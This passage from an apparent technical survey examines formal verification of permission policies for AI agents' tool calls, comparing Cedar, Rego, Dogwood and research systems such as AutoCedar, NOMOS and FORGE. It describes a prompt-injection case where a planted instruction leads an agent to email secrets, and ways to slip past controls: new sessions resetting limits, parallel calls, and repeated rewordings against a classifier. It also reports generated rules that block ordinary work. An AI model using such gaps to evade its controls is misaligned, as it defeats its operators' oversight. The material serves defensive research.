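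The accounts of AgentCore's checks are AWS's own descriptions and examples. They show which faults the checks can detect, but not how often customers make them or how many the checks miss. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, AWS now has customers write rules in Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar rule and also allows conditions on earlier actions and guardrail scores.

### The case for Rego

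Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, can express much more than Cedar. This Rego policy lets an agent send an email only if every recipient has an address at the company:

```
package agent

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "send_email"
  every address in input.args.to {
    endswith(address, "@example.com")
  }
}
```

Cedar cannot express this for a list of arbitrary length, because it cannot test the ending of each address. A policy author could instead list every permitted address, or the gateway could test the addresses and pass Cedar the result as a true-or-false value. In the second case, the analysis would not check whether the gateway's test is correct.

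Rego also has no built-in `permit` or `forbid`. The policy writer decides what the results mean and how to resolve conflicts, and can return `ask` as a third result. A Rego policy can therefore reproduce the conflict rule of any agent discussed earlier. But a reader must work out that rule from the code, whereas every Cedar policy uses the same one.

| | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rule | forbid overrides permit | the author writes it |
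| Results | allow or deny | any structured data |
| Text matching | patterns with stars | regular expressions and other functions |
| Worst-case evaluation time | polynomial | exponential |
| Proving two policies equivalent | always decidable for well-typed rules | undecidable in general |

The last two rows follow Cutler and colleagues' comparison. Rego is based on Datalog, a logic programming language, and no procedure can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. A team could still analyse simple Rego policies by using only comparisons and fixed patterns and translating those into formulas, but it would have to enforce these limits itself.

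Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, also found that Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego in three example applications. All three depend on nested groups, which Cedar supports directly and Rego has to search, and the researchers acknowledge that preparing the group data in advance would make Rego much faster. The difference matters little for most agents, because Rego's median time in the document-sharing example was below a thousandth of a second, far less than a language model usually takes to generate its next call.

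Doyensec's tests provide a comparison from outside Amazon. Cedar passed 11 of the 12 tests that Doyensec ran on it, and Rego passed 5 of 18. Rego's failures included built-in functions with side effects and deny rules that depend on undefined values. The totals are a poor basis for ranking the languages, as the testers warn. Rego failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed the same test with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests the timings were noisy. The scenarios also build on an earlier study that AWS commissioned, and Teleport's own product was among the four systems tested.

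Rego makes sense for a team that already uses it elsewhere or needs rules that Cedar cannot express. It works with the server-management system Kubernetes and the infrastructure tool Terraform, among others. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses Rego partly for its readable syntax. The paper evaluates its Rego policies on whether they compile, pass a style check and give the right answers on test requests.

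Cedar makes more sense when several people edit a policy and need to know exactly what each change allows. The five example rules need only tool names, exact values and simple patterns, so Cedar can express them directly, except for the ask default, which needs a second policy.

A language can give up still more to get stronger proofs. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, object that differential testing leaves a gap between a formal model and the code that enforces it. Their system generates the enforcing code from a specification, and a single proof covers every policy in the language, provided the tools that generate and compile the code are correct. Rules in this language can only permit, so they never conflict. But the language has no wildcards, and the version they built holds only eight rules at a time. To let an agent read everything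 except the secrets folder, a policy author would have to list every permitted file.

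## Can permission rules written by a language model be verified?

AgentCore can use a language model to draft Cedar rules from an English description, and it then checks the rules for general faults. Other systems do the same with existing prose policies, such as a customer-service manual or an agent's instructions. A solver can check these rules as easily as rules written by a person, but only against another formal statement. If a model also writes that statement, it may contain the same misreading as the rules.

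### What the solver has to compare

Let I be the set of calls that an organisation wants its agent to make without approval. The policy is correct if A(P) = I. No program can check this directly because only the user knows what the informal text means, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains. A solver can only compare A(P) with a formal stand-in for I, called T. If T differs from I, a proof that A(P) = T means the policy is wrong.

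Suppose a handbook lets the agent use git but forbids every push except one to the branch `docs`. A model writes a permit rule for the git tools and adds this rule:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"git_push",
  resource
)
when { context.input.branch == "docs" };
```

The model has reversed the exception, so the agent may push to any branch except `docs`. The rule would still pass all the general checks described so far, because it has the right types, does not completely cancel the permit rule, and does not make any action impossible.

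Ordinary software has the same problem. In an example from *claimcheck* (2026), the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

### AutoCedar's floors and ceilings

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds the target T from pieces small enough to review one at a time. A language model reads the requirements and proposes declarations for the Cedar schema, a map of which sentences constrain which requests, and a Cedar condition for each of those sentences. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece. AutoCedar then calculates T from the approved pieces and freezes it before the model writes the final policy.

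The target consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow. A ceiling is an upper limit, and the policy must deny every request outside it. Consider three sentences about pushes:

1. The agent may push the branch `docs` to `origin`.
2. Nobody may force a push.
3. The agent may not push in any other case.

The first sentence describes a way to get permission, and the second restricts every such way. AutoCedar joins them with "and", so the floor contains every unforced push of `docs` to `origin`. The third sentence makes the list of permissions complete, so the ceiling is the union of all floors, which here is the same set. For the push tool, the final policy must satisfy

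floor ⊆ A(P) ⊆ ceiling,

and only one allowed set does.

Without the third sentence, the list of permissions might be incomplete, so only the restrictions become ceilings. A policy that lets the agent push to `main` without force would then pass. If the document doesn't say whether the list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer, once for each combination of user type, action and resource type. An action that the document never mentions has no target, so no check rejects a rule that permits it.

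The reviewer must also catch mistakes in the schema. In the paper's main example, a musician lets band members download an album. If the schema gives each user a role such as "band member", members of any band can download it. All later checks use the same schema, so none of them can detect the error.

Once the target is fixed, the model writes a candidate policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler compares it with each floor and ceiling. If the candidate allows a request outside a ceiling, AutoCedar returns the counterexample and instructs the model to tighten the policy. If the candidate denies a request inside a floor, the model has to loosen the policy. Without these instructions, a model might loosen a policy that already allows too much. In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, a conference-management system, the first candidate stopped reviewers from reading their own reviews, and the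 second passed all 79 checks. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

### Why contradictions go back to a reviewer

Deny-overrides can hide a contradiction in the source document. Suppose one sentence lets the agent push `docs` to `origin` and another bans all pushes to `origin`. In a direct translation, the permission would never take effect, like R3 in Claude Code, even if the writer meant it as an exception.

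In AutoCedar, the floor for this permission would require the remote to be `origin` and not to be `origin`, so the floor would be empty. The program looks for a smallest set of contradictory conditions. It then either returns those conditions to the model for another round of proposals and review, or stops and reports them.

AutoCedar treats partial conflicts differently. In the album example, one sentence lets band members download any track and another forbids anyone to download embargoed tracks. AutoCedar adds the embargo to every floor and gives no warning, because the floors still contain requests. The prohibition takes precedence, as it would under deny-overrides. The reviewer has at least approved the map that treats the embargo as a restriction on everyone.

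### How often AutoCedar's policies are right

Vatsa and colleagues first tested AutoCedar's policy search on 221 tasks that came with a finished schema and target. It found a passing policy for every task with each of two models, in fewer than three attempts on average. On 100 of these tasks, the model passed 84 when it saw the target and got one attempt, 94 when it could retry with the verifier's raw output, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directed feedback.

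This search matters less when AutoCedar calculates the target itself, because joining the floors already produces a policy that passes every check. The target is then the main source of error. Two further experiments compared the whole result with direct generation, in which the same model writes the policy without AutoCedar. One used 200 reference policies that a deterministic compiler had produced from structured specifications. The other used 316 access requests based on requirements for software in healthcare, education and conference management.

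| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference | 178 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Requests that the generated schema can express | 270 of 316 | 253 of 316 |
| Expressible requests decided correctly | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies and proved that each met its own target. Nineteen of them still differed from the reference, and in all 19 the target was wrong. In 17 of these, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied, so about one in twelve of the proved policies gave access that it should not have.

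The error rate could be higher on real documents, because a model wrote the requirements for these 200 cases from the structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit. The researchers also did not test how well people perform as AutoCedar's reviewers.

### Critics without a separate target

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe a simpler pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. Their program builds a Cedar schema from the agent's tool descriptions, and a language model then writes rules from the agent's instructions and policy documents.

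Two critics review each draft. The hard critic uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The soft critic, another language model, judges whether the rules match the document. The first model revises its draft until both critics accept it. Only the soft critic checks the rules against the document, so the match is not formally proven.

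The researchers tested the result on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. An earlier team had written a policy of 88 rules for it and implemented 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues had their pipeline translate the same document, and used another model to convert further restrictions from the earlier team's server code. They then replayed the recorded runs and counted how many their policy would have blocked:

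| Tasks | All recorded runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 431 of 900 | 253 of 259 |
| adversarial | 119 of 149 | 99 of 99 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the document than the 23 handwritten ones, but a policy that denied every write would have blocked all 358 runs with an attempted write. Two of the generated rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a write, each fired 416 times. Even if those refusals are correct under the 88 rules, an agent that behaved as in the recordings could have finished almost no task that needed a write. The study measured coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, although Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict.

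### NOMOS: checking whether a rule can work

The NOMOS system, by Yu and colleagues, checks whether each generated rule can function with the tools it names, without using a solver or a target. For each clause of a written policy, a language model selects a blocking condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the samples.

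Before the vote, a deterministic program checks each candidate against the tools' descriptions and two tables that people prepare in advance. One table lists the tools that can clear each condition. The other lists the arguments that each condition reads. The researchers applied this to airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
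|---|---|---|
| blocks the tool that would clear its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| demands confirmation for read-only calls | 5 | 0 |
| reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| has a condition that no available tool can clear | 5 | 0 |
| applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The first defect can make every conversation fail. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The program repairs the rule by removing any tool that can clear its condition from the list of tools it blocks.

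These percentages count candidates from five overlapping samples, so they do not measure the share of distinct rules that were defective. In a separate test with all the checks and the vote turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that would have gone into use could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors on the airline policy. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, which the airline had no tool to perform.

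The checks look at one rule at a time. Two rules can each block the tool that would clear the other's condition, and NOMOS loads such a pair without a warning. Finding this deadlock would require analyzing the whole rule set.

### Fewer violations, at a price

Yu and colleagues then used the compiled rules to control an agent. The first two rows of the table show the share of state-changing calls that broke the written policy, including the airline figures reported earlier. The other rows show the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The last four rows come from AgentDojo, for which the researchers wrote the policies themselves.

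| Measure | Without rules | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail: calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking: tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel: tasks completed | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace: tasks completed | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack: tasks completed | 90.5% | 14.3% |

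In the airline test, the agent made a third as many changes with the rules as without them, because NOMOS refused 226 attempts. Many of the refused changes would have been mistakes, so the agent didn't complete fewer tasks. In the retail test, it made almost as many changes with the rules as without them, so inactivity doesn't explain the lower violation rate there.

The losses on Slack occur because the rules let the agent message only people and channels, and open only links, that the user has named. A user might ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link it found in the workspace. The rule blocks that link just as it would block one planted by an attacker. All of these rules passed the static checks, which do not measure how much useful work a rule prevents.

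### Proofs about code, records and single calls

The next three systems do use a solver or a proof tool, but they apply it to different objects.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a policy as a Python function p. From the same request, a model also writes a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. A program verifier then tries to prove

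{precondition} p {postcondition},

which means that if the precondition holds when p starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract. The two come from the same text, so a shared misreading passes the verifier. The paper accordingly states that the proof is only as good as the user's own check of the contract.

When the agent runs, another model call extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. The proof does not cover this step. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text gives the recipients as `alex@example.com` and "Dona Jhonson". The expected output lists the second as `dona@example.com`, an address that does not appear in the text. A proved rule about recipients would then check an address that the agent might not use.

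VeriGuard reduced successful attacks in Agent Security Bench to zero with four models, but so did a language model that judged compliance directly. Agents completed more of their ordinary tasks under VeriGuard than under the direct judge, 63.3 percent compared with 40.2 percent when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attack success reached zero before the researchers added formal verification, so the benchmark does not show what verification contributes to security.

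*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) verifies a whole set of rules before deployment. It describes each call by a record with a fixed list of fields, such as whether the task permits the tool and where an argument came from, and each field has finitely many values. Z3 searches for a record on which the policy's decision breaks a security assertion. If it finds one, a model revises the rules. The rules go into use only after an administrator has reviewed them and Z3 has shown that no assertion has a counterexample. A language model fills in some of the fields, and, as in VEPA, the rules cannot correct its mistakes.

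ActGov also shows that proving rules secure does little to establish that they are useful. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way, an agent completed 76.7 percent of ordinary tasks without a defence, 60.0 percent with rules developed for AgentDyn, and 10.0 percent with verified rules developed for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but the assertions did not require the agent to be able to complete any task.

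In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use the Z3 solver to check tool calls while the agent is running. A language model extracts facts from the conversation, and Z3 checks whether the call is consistent with formulas for the written policy. The call runs if the combined formula is satisfiable. If the translation of the policy into formulas omits a rule, calls which that rule would have blocked can therefore run, as if the policy's default were allow.

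The airline's cancellation rule shows the effect. Let w mean "the customer booked within the last 24 hours" and a mean "the customer may cancel". An automated translation produced

w ⇒ a.

This formula says nothing about older bookings. If w is false, a can still be true, so the solver accepts the cancellation. The policy intended

a ⇒ (w ∨ another accepted reason).

People usually read a list of permitted cases as complete, but a solver needs an explicit statement that it is. AutoCedar's question about completeness addresses the same ambiguity. Winston and colleagues tried four ways to translate the policy. The third produced about 600 lines of formulas, which a language model judged to cover roughly 95 percent of the document, but many rules were still too weak. The researchers corrected the formulas by hand for the final experiment. With GPT-4.1, now an old model, invalid calls fell from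 about half of attempted changes to 29 percent, but the agent also made fewer correct changes.

| System | What it establishes | When | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | the policy allows every floor and stays within every ceiling | before deployment | a target built from approved pieces |
| Mondl's pipeline | the rules are well formed and do not contradict each other | before deployment | a list of general faults |
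| NOMOS | each rule can function with its tools (no proof) | when rules are compiled and, in part, when they load | tool descriptions and two tables |
| VeriGuard | the policy code meets its contract | before deployment | a contract generated from the same request |
| ActGov | no possible record breaks a security assertion | before deployment | predefined assertions |
| Winston's checker | one call does not contradict the policy's formulas | at every call | formulas corrected by hand |

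### Is a consistent policy good enough?

There is a practical case for checking only consistency, because the checks need no formal statement of intent, take little computation, and find serious faults. Yu and colleagues point out that none of the structural defects they observed required a solver to detect. A team that deploys generated rules without such checks may find that more than half of the rules cannot work.

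The reversed rule for `docs` shows the limit of this argument, and NOMOS produced a similar error in practice. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense, and the rule passed every static check.

The researchers found the problem by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without rules had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, so they could remove it from the payment tool and keep it on the other. A replay needs no formal specification. But like VEPA's replays, it covers only recorded cases, and it misses rules that are too permissive because they cause no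 refusals. As the MedAgentBench figures show, a high refusal rate does not prove that a rule is too strict, because the recorded agent may have broken the policy.

Human review can catch errors in both directions, since the reviewer may know what the organisation wants. It is unclear how reliably people do this. *Soteria* (2026) reports that writing the specifications for each of three benchmarks took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. The researchers still had to correct some specifications and add missing ones while auditing their results. *claimcheck* tries to make review easier by having a model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement. The model can't fill gaps from the original text, so a condition missing from the specification should also be missing from the English version. AutoCedar also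 shows the reviewer each condition in plain English next to its source sentence.

A solver can check rules against an independently written specification. *MANTRA* (2026) uses two formal descriptions of the same procedures, one of how the tools behave and one of what compliance requires. The solver Z3 searches for a sequence of tool calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two descriptions conflict. Any such sequence means that at least one description is wrong, and a person can decide which.

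Agreement between two specifications is weaker evidence, because both can contain the same mistake. Yu and colleagues measured violations with rules they had written by hand, separately from the compiled ones. Both sets stopped customers with basic-economy tickets from changing only their cabin, although the airline's policy permits it. Comparing the sets could not reveal this error, which was found when another language model read the full policy and reviewed individual refusals. A similar audit found two retail clauses that the handwritten rules did not fully cover. After the researchers added them, the measured violation rate under NOMOS rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

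Writing a full second specification by hand would remove much of the benefit of generating the rules, so a team can write one only for the calls that matter most. For the git agent, a person could state that `git_status` must be allowed and that no push may be allowed except an unforced one to `docs` on `origin`. These two statements are a floor and a ceiling in AutoCedar's sense, and Cedar's tools can check every new draft against them. The reversed rule would fail this check, with a push to another branch as the counterexample. For all other calls, the team would still depend on the model's reading of the handbook.

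## Can rules about earlier actions or a model's judgement be analysed?

Every rule checked so far depends only on the call itself and the facts supplied with it. Some restrictions also depend on what the agent did earlier, or on whether a classifier flags a message as suspicious. A program can enforce such rules, but proving what they allow is harder because a solver has to account for every possible history and classifier result.

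### From single calls to sequences

Consider three rules for an office agent:

- Send nothing outside the company after reading a secret.
- Issue at most three refunds.
- Get approval before transferring money.

Suppose the agent reads `README` and then emails a customer. In another session, it reads `secrets/key` and sends the same email. The first rule permits only the first email, but P(c) depends only on the call, and the two emails are the same call, so the policy must allow both or block both. The policy could forbid all outside email or all reading of secrets, but either ban would also block work that the rule permits.

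The policy needs the history as a second input. Let h be the calls made so far, with their results, and P(h, c) the decision on call c after h. If we leave the results out of the notation, the policy now allows a set of sequences:

T(P) = { (c₁, …, cₙ) : P((c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), cᵢ) = allow for every i }

A counterexample is then a sequence of actions, such as a read of `secrets/key` followed by an email to an outside address. The refund rule holds if no sequence in T(P) contains four refunds.

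Enforcing a limit on a total also requires a record of earlier actions. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, combines a rule that a refund may not exceed the purchase price with a rule that each order gets only one refund. Together they cap total refunds at what customers paid, whatever a planted instruction makes the agent attempt. Under the first rule alone, an agent could refund a $50 order a hundred times and pay out $5,000.

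Rules about earlier actions also make the effects of edits harder to predict. Without such rules, adding an allow rule under deny-overrides never blocks anything. But suppose a policy blocks email once an agent has read a secret, and an agent tries to read a secret and then send an email. If the policy denies the read because no rule allows it, the email goes out. If someone adds a rule that allows the read, the email is blocked. A change-impact analysis that looks only at the newly allowed read would miss the blocked email.

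### Deciding from a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that checks each action against the events that may have influenced it. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with a link from each event to the later events that depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into facts and applies rules written in Datalog, the logic programming language on which Rego is based.

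The rules derive new facts, including `Allow` and `Deny` for the action being checked. If they derive both, FORGE denies the action (deny-overrides), and if they derive neither, it applies a default. Conditions in FORGE's rules can refer to the past, unlike those in the earlier deny-overrides policies.

The paper's main example blocks an external send that untrusted input has influenced and that carries a secret:

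```
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second and fourth rules are recursive: an event carries a secret, or a taint, if it depends on an event that does. They pass both labels along a chain of any length. Here a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction:

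| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | a system message configures the agent | no | no |
| v₁ | the user asks for the summary | no | no |
| v₂ | the agent calls for the vendor's document | no | no |
| v₃ | the document arrives | yes | no |
| v₄ | the agent calls for an internal file | yes | no |
| v₅ | the file's sensitive contents arrive | yes | yes |
| v₆ | the agent tries to email an outside address | yes | yes |

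Event v₆ is an external send with both labels, so FORGE derives `Deny` and blocks the email. If the agent had read the internal file without the vendor's document, v₆ would not be tainted and the email would go out, assuming the default is to allow. Deleting `Tainted(x)` from the last line would enforce the stricter rule about secrets.

A missing fact counts as false in Datalog, so if FORGE fails to label the internal file as sensitive, the email is sent. But if a rule denies calls that lack approval, a missing approval record blocks the call. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee enforcement only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the events correctly.

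### What FORGE's tests measured

The researchers tested different policies in different settings:

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified files | attacks that stole data | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drug-safety research | unauthorised database queries in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline service | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail service | tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
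| AgentDojo | successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

Only the first test used the rule explained above. It ran a single attack scenario five times on one older model, GPT-4.1-mini. The rule worked as designed, but this is little evidence about other attacks. The airline and retail tests used three stronger models. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try again, which may explain why enforcement helped agents finish their tasks.

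The AgentDojo results show that a broad history rule can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. When a model writes a message, FORGE links it to everything the model has received in the conversation, so one untrusted page taints every message the model writes afterwards. Under a policy that refused consequential calls after any untrusted content, agents completed 33.2 percent of ordinary tasks. The policy in the table instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where its arguments came from. It let through slightly more attacks, 0.9 percent compared with 0.6, but agents completed almost twice as many tasks.

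FORGE can also require actions to happen in a certain order. In a trial with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, it blocked `git push` until two security scans had covered every recent edit. A pattern that matches only the push command could not express that rule. But Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a policy author has to handle timestamps by hand to set a limit such as three refunds an hour.

FORGE's decision on one action always terminates, because the recorded history is finite. A proof about the policy has to cover every history that could arise. Palumbo and colleagues list several checks that people can run before deployment:

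- whether allow and deny rules contradict each other
- whether a more general rule makes another redundant
- under which conditions the policy blocks a sensitive action

The last check could expose the gap in the email rule. A search for an external send that has a secret and is not denied returns a case with no untrusted input. According to the paper, these checks are not always complete for recursive policies. Its experiments measure compliance, task success and overhead, but not how many mistakes the checks find.

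### Dogwood adds history to Cedar

AWS released Dogwood, AgentCore's extension of Cedar, as an open-source language in August 2026. Its temporal conditions depend on earlier events in the same session, and its guardrail conditions use a classifier's output. Dogwood keeps Cedar's rule for resolving conflicts and its default decision.

This rule, with shortened tool names, blocks email after the agent has asked to read a secret:

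```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"read_secret"::request{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The operator `formerly within` checks whether a matching event occurred within a time window. Other operators count events, add up amounts or test whether something has happened since an earlier event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives patterns for the other two rules. One forbids a fourth money transfer within five minutes, and the same form would limit refunds. Another permits a transfer only if an approval came within the last hour and no transfer has finished since.

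AWS's *Temporal policies* gives 24 hours as the longest window for these rules, so the example rule lets the agent send email again a day after reading the secret. Each condition checks only the actions in its own session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller who starts a new session gets three more transfers. Brooker's cap on refunds would fail in the same way if each session kept its own record of refunded orders. Adding or changing a temporal rule also ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so an agent that still has the secret in its conversation could then email it.

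Rules about sequences can also fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an example from AWS with a $5,000 limit on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them finishes. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time and all three are allowed, whereas a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

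The single-use approval has the same weakness. It permits a transfer if none has finished since the approval, so two transfers requested together can both run on one approval. AWS advises callers to wait for one call's response before making another that depends on it, but a permission rule should not have to rely on the agent following that advice.

A solver that searched through sequences could find this fault, but Cedar's analysis tools cannot because they do not support temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, AWS says this is why it made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A team that adds one temporal rule can therefore no longer analyse its full policy with those tools, though it can still analyse the plain Cedar rules on their own.

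Dogwood's core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which describes sequences of time-stamped events that carry data. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) describes a verified program for this logic that checks the explanations a monitor gives for its verdicts. Such a checker can confirm that a rule held or failed on one recorded sequence, but it cannot show what the rule would allow on others.

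### A classifier's verdict as an unknown

A guardrail condition might depend on whether a classifier finds personal data in a message, or on the score it gives for likely prompt injection. A solver cannot usefully analyse the inside of a large neural network, but it can treat the classifier's verdict as an unknown true-or-false value. Any property it proves then holds whatever the classifier returns.

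One of AWS's examples permits a transfer under three conditions. Let

- t mean that the day's transfers total less than 60,000
- g mean that the guardrail finds no account number in the request
- b mean that the user belongs to a blocked group.

If no other rule permits transfers, the policy allows one exactly when F = t ∧ g ∧ ¬b. Let n mean that the request really does contain an account number. A solver gives these answers:

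| Question | Formula | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Can a blocked user make a transfer? | F ∧ b | none |
| Can a transfer run after the guardrail reports an account number? | F ∧ ¬g | none |
| Can a transfer run if the request contains an account number? | F ∧ n | t, g and n true, b false |
| Can that happen if the guardrail never misses one? | F ∧ n ∧ (n ⇒ ¬g) | none |

The first two proofs hold even if the guardrail's judgement is wrong. In the third row, the solver returns a case in which the guardrail misses the number. Nothing in the policy connects g with n, so the solver cannot rule this case out. The last row rules it out, but only by assuming that the guardrail is perfect. Testing would have to support that assumption, and no classifier is likely to meet it.

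A message's score should be encoded as a single unknown number. Suppose one rule blocks messages that score above 0.8 and another asks about those above 0.5. If each threshold were encoded as a separate true-or-false value, the solver could return an impossible case in which a message scores above 0.8 but not above 0.5. However, if the program calls a language model twice on the same message, the answers may differ, so each call needs its own unknown.

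The same reasoning applies to updates. Replacing a classifier changes g to a new unknown, g′, and the solver can always find a case in which the old classifier objects and the new one does not. Unless other rules block every such case, the comparison will report an expansion, even if the new classifier is far more accurate.

Rules about earlier actions can limit the damage from errors that a solver cannot measure. Suppose a guardrail misses 2 percent of requests that contain an account number, and an agent tries 50 wordings. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A rule that blocks further attempts after the first refusal reduces this to 2 percent within a session, as long as the agent makes one attempt at a time. But one false alarm then blocks harmless transfers too. A solver that handles sequences could prove that no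 transfer follows a refusal, but the 2 percent miss rate has to be measured.

Palumbo and colleagues also let Datalog rules call classifiers, whose scores become true or false facts. They suggest a later version could carry the classifiers' uncertainty through to the decision.

### Analysing part of the problem

Temporal conditions can be treated as unknowns, as verdicts can. Under deny-overrides, an analyst can replace every temporal condition in a permit rule with "true" and every one in a forbid rule with "false". The resulting policy doesn't depend on history and allows at least everything the real policy allows after any history. If this policy allows no push to `main`, the agent can never make one. The method fits Dogwood well because, as InfoQ reports, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition first and passes the result to Cedar as an ordinary value. But the replacement removes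 the rule about email after a secret, so the method cannot be used to prove anything about that rule.

The established practice for working agents is to analyse only rules that don't depend on earlier actions, as AWS does with Cedar in AgentCore. NVIDIA is taking the same approach with OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) says one reason for choosing Cedar is that comparing its policies is decidable, and leaves temporal policies for later.

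A bounded search covers history up to a fixed length. The analyst makes one copy of the call's variables for each step, applies the policy at every step and uses a solver to look for a sequence that breaks the property. For the single-use approval, four events are enough: a request for approval, its response and two transfer requests. MANTRA, described in the previous section, uses this kind of search on agents' procedures. If the search finds no violation, a longer sequence may still break the property. With a bound of three calls, even a policy with no limit on refunds would pass the test for "at most three".

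*SMT-based satisfiability of first-order LTL with event freezing functions and metric operators* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2019) presents solver methods for temporal formulas that refer to the past and to time limits. It covers temporal logic in general, not agent policies.

Some rules allow a proof for sequences of any length, because the policy needs to remember only a little. The rule about secrets needs one true-or-false value, s, for "the agent has read a secret". The proof then takes three checks, each about a single step:

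1. At the start, s is false and the agent has read nothing.
2. Every allowed read of a secret sets s to true, and no call sets it back.
3. The policy allows an outside email only if s is false.

By induction, no allowed sequence contains an outside email after a secret. A refund limit needs a counter from 0 to 3, and an approval needs another true-or-false value, so the three rules together have 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 states. Counting refunds separately for each customer makes this number grow quickly. A limit of three refunds for each of ten customers requires 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Time windows add more states because the policy must record when each event happened.

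*Tether* (2026) applies this idea to agents, with a policy engine that keeps a security state and updates it after each action. Its design includes computer-checked verification.

AWS has moved beyond the position it took in August. Its Greenlight service, available in preview since early December 2026, drafts rules with a language model and analyses them before they take effect. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson describes a solver that works through every order in which the agent could call its tools. Rules can depend on earlier events in the task, and the service looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading secrets and sending email. According to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), teams can also see which recorded calls a proposed change would block.

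If the service works as Dickson describes, it covers the question that Cedar's tools leave out. So far the only evidence is product descriptions, with no measurements on real policies. Dickson notes that some checks end without an answer, and that the analysis assumes tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returned "verified", it would satisfy an approval rule and the proof would still succeed.

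## Does a proof about the rules show what the agent can do?

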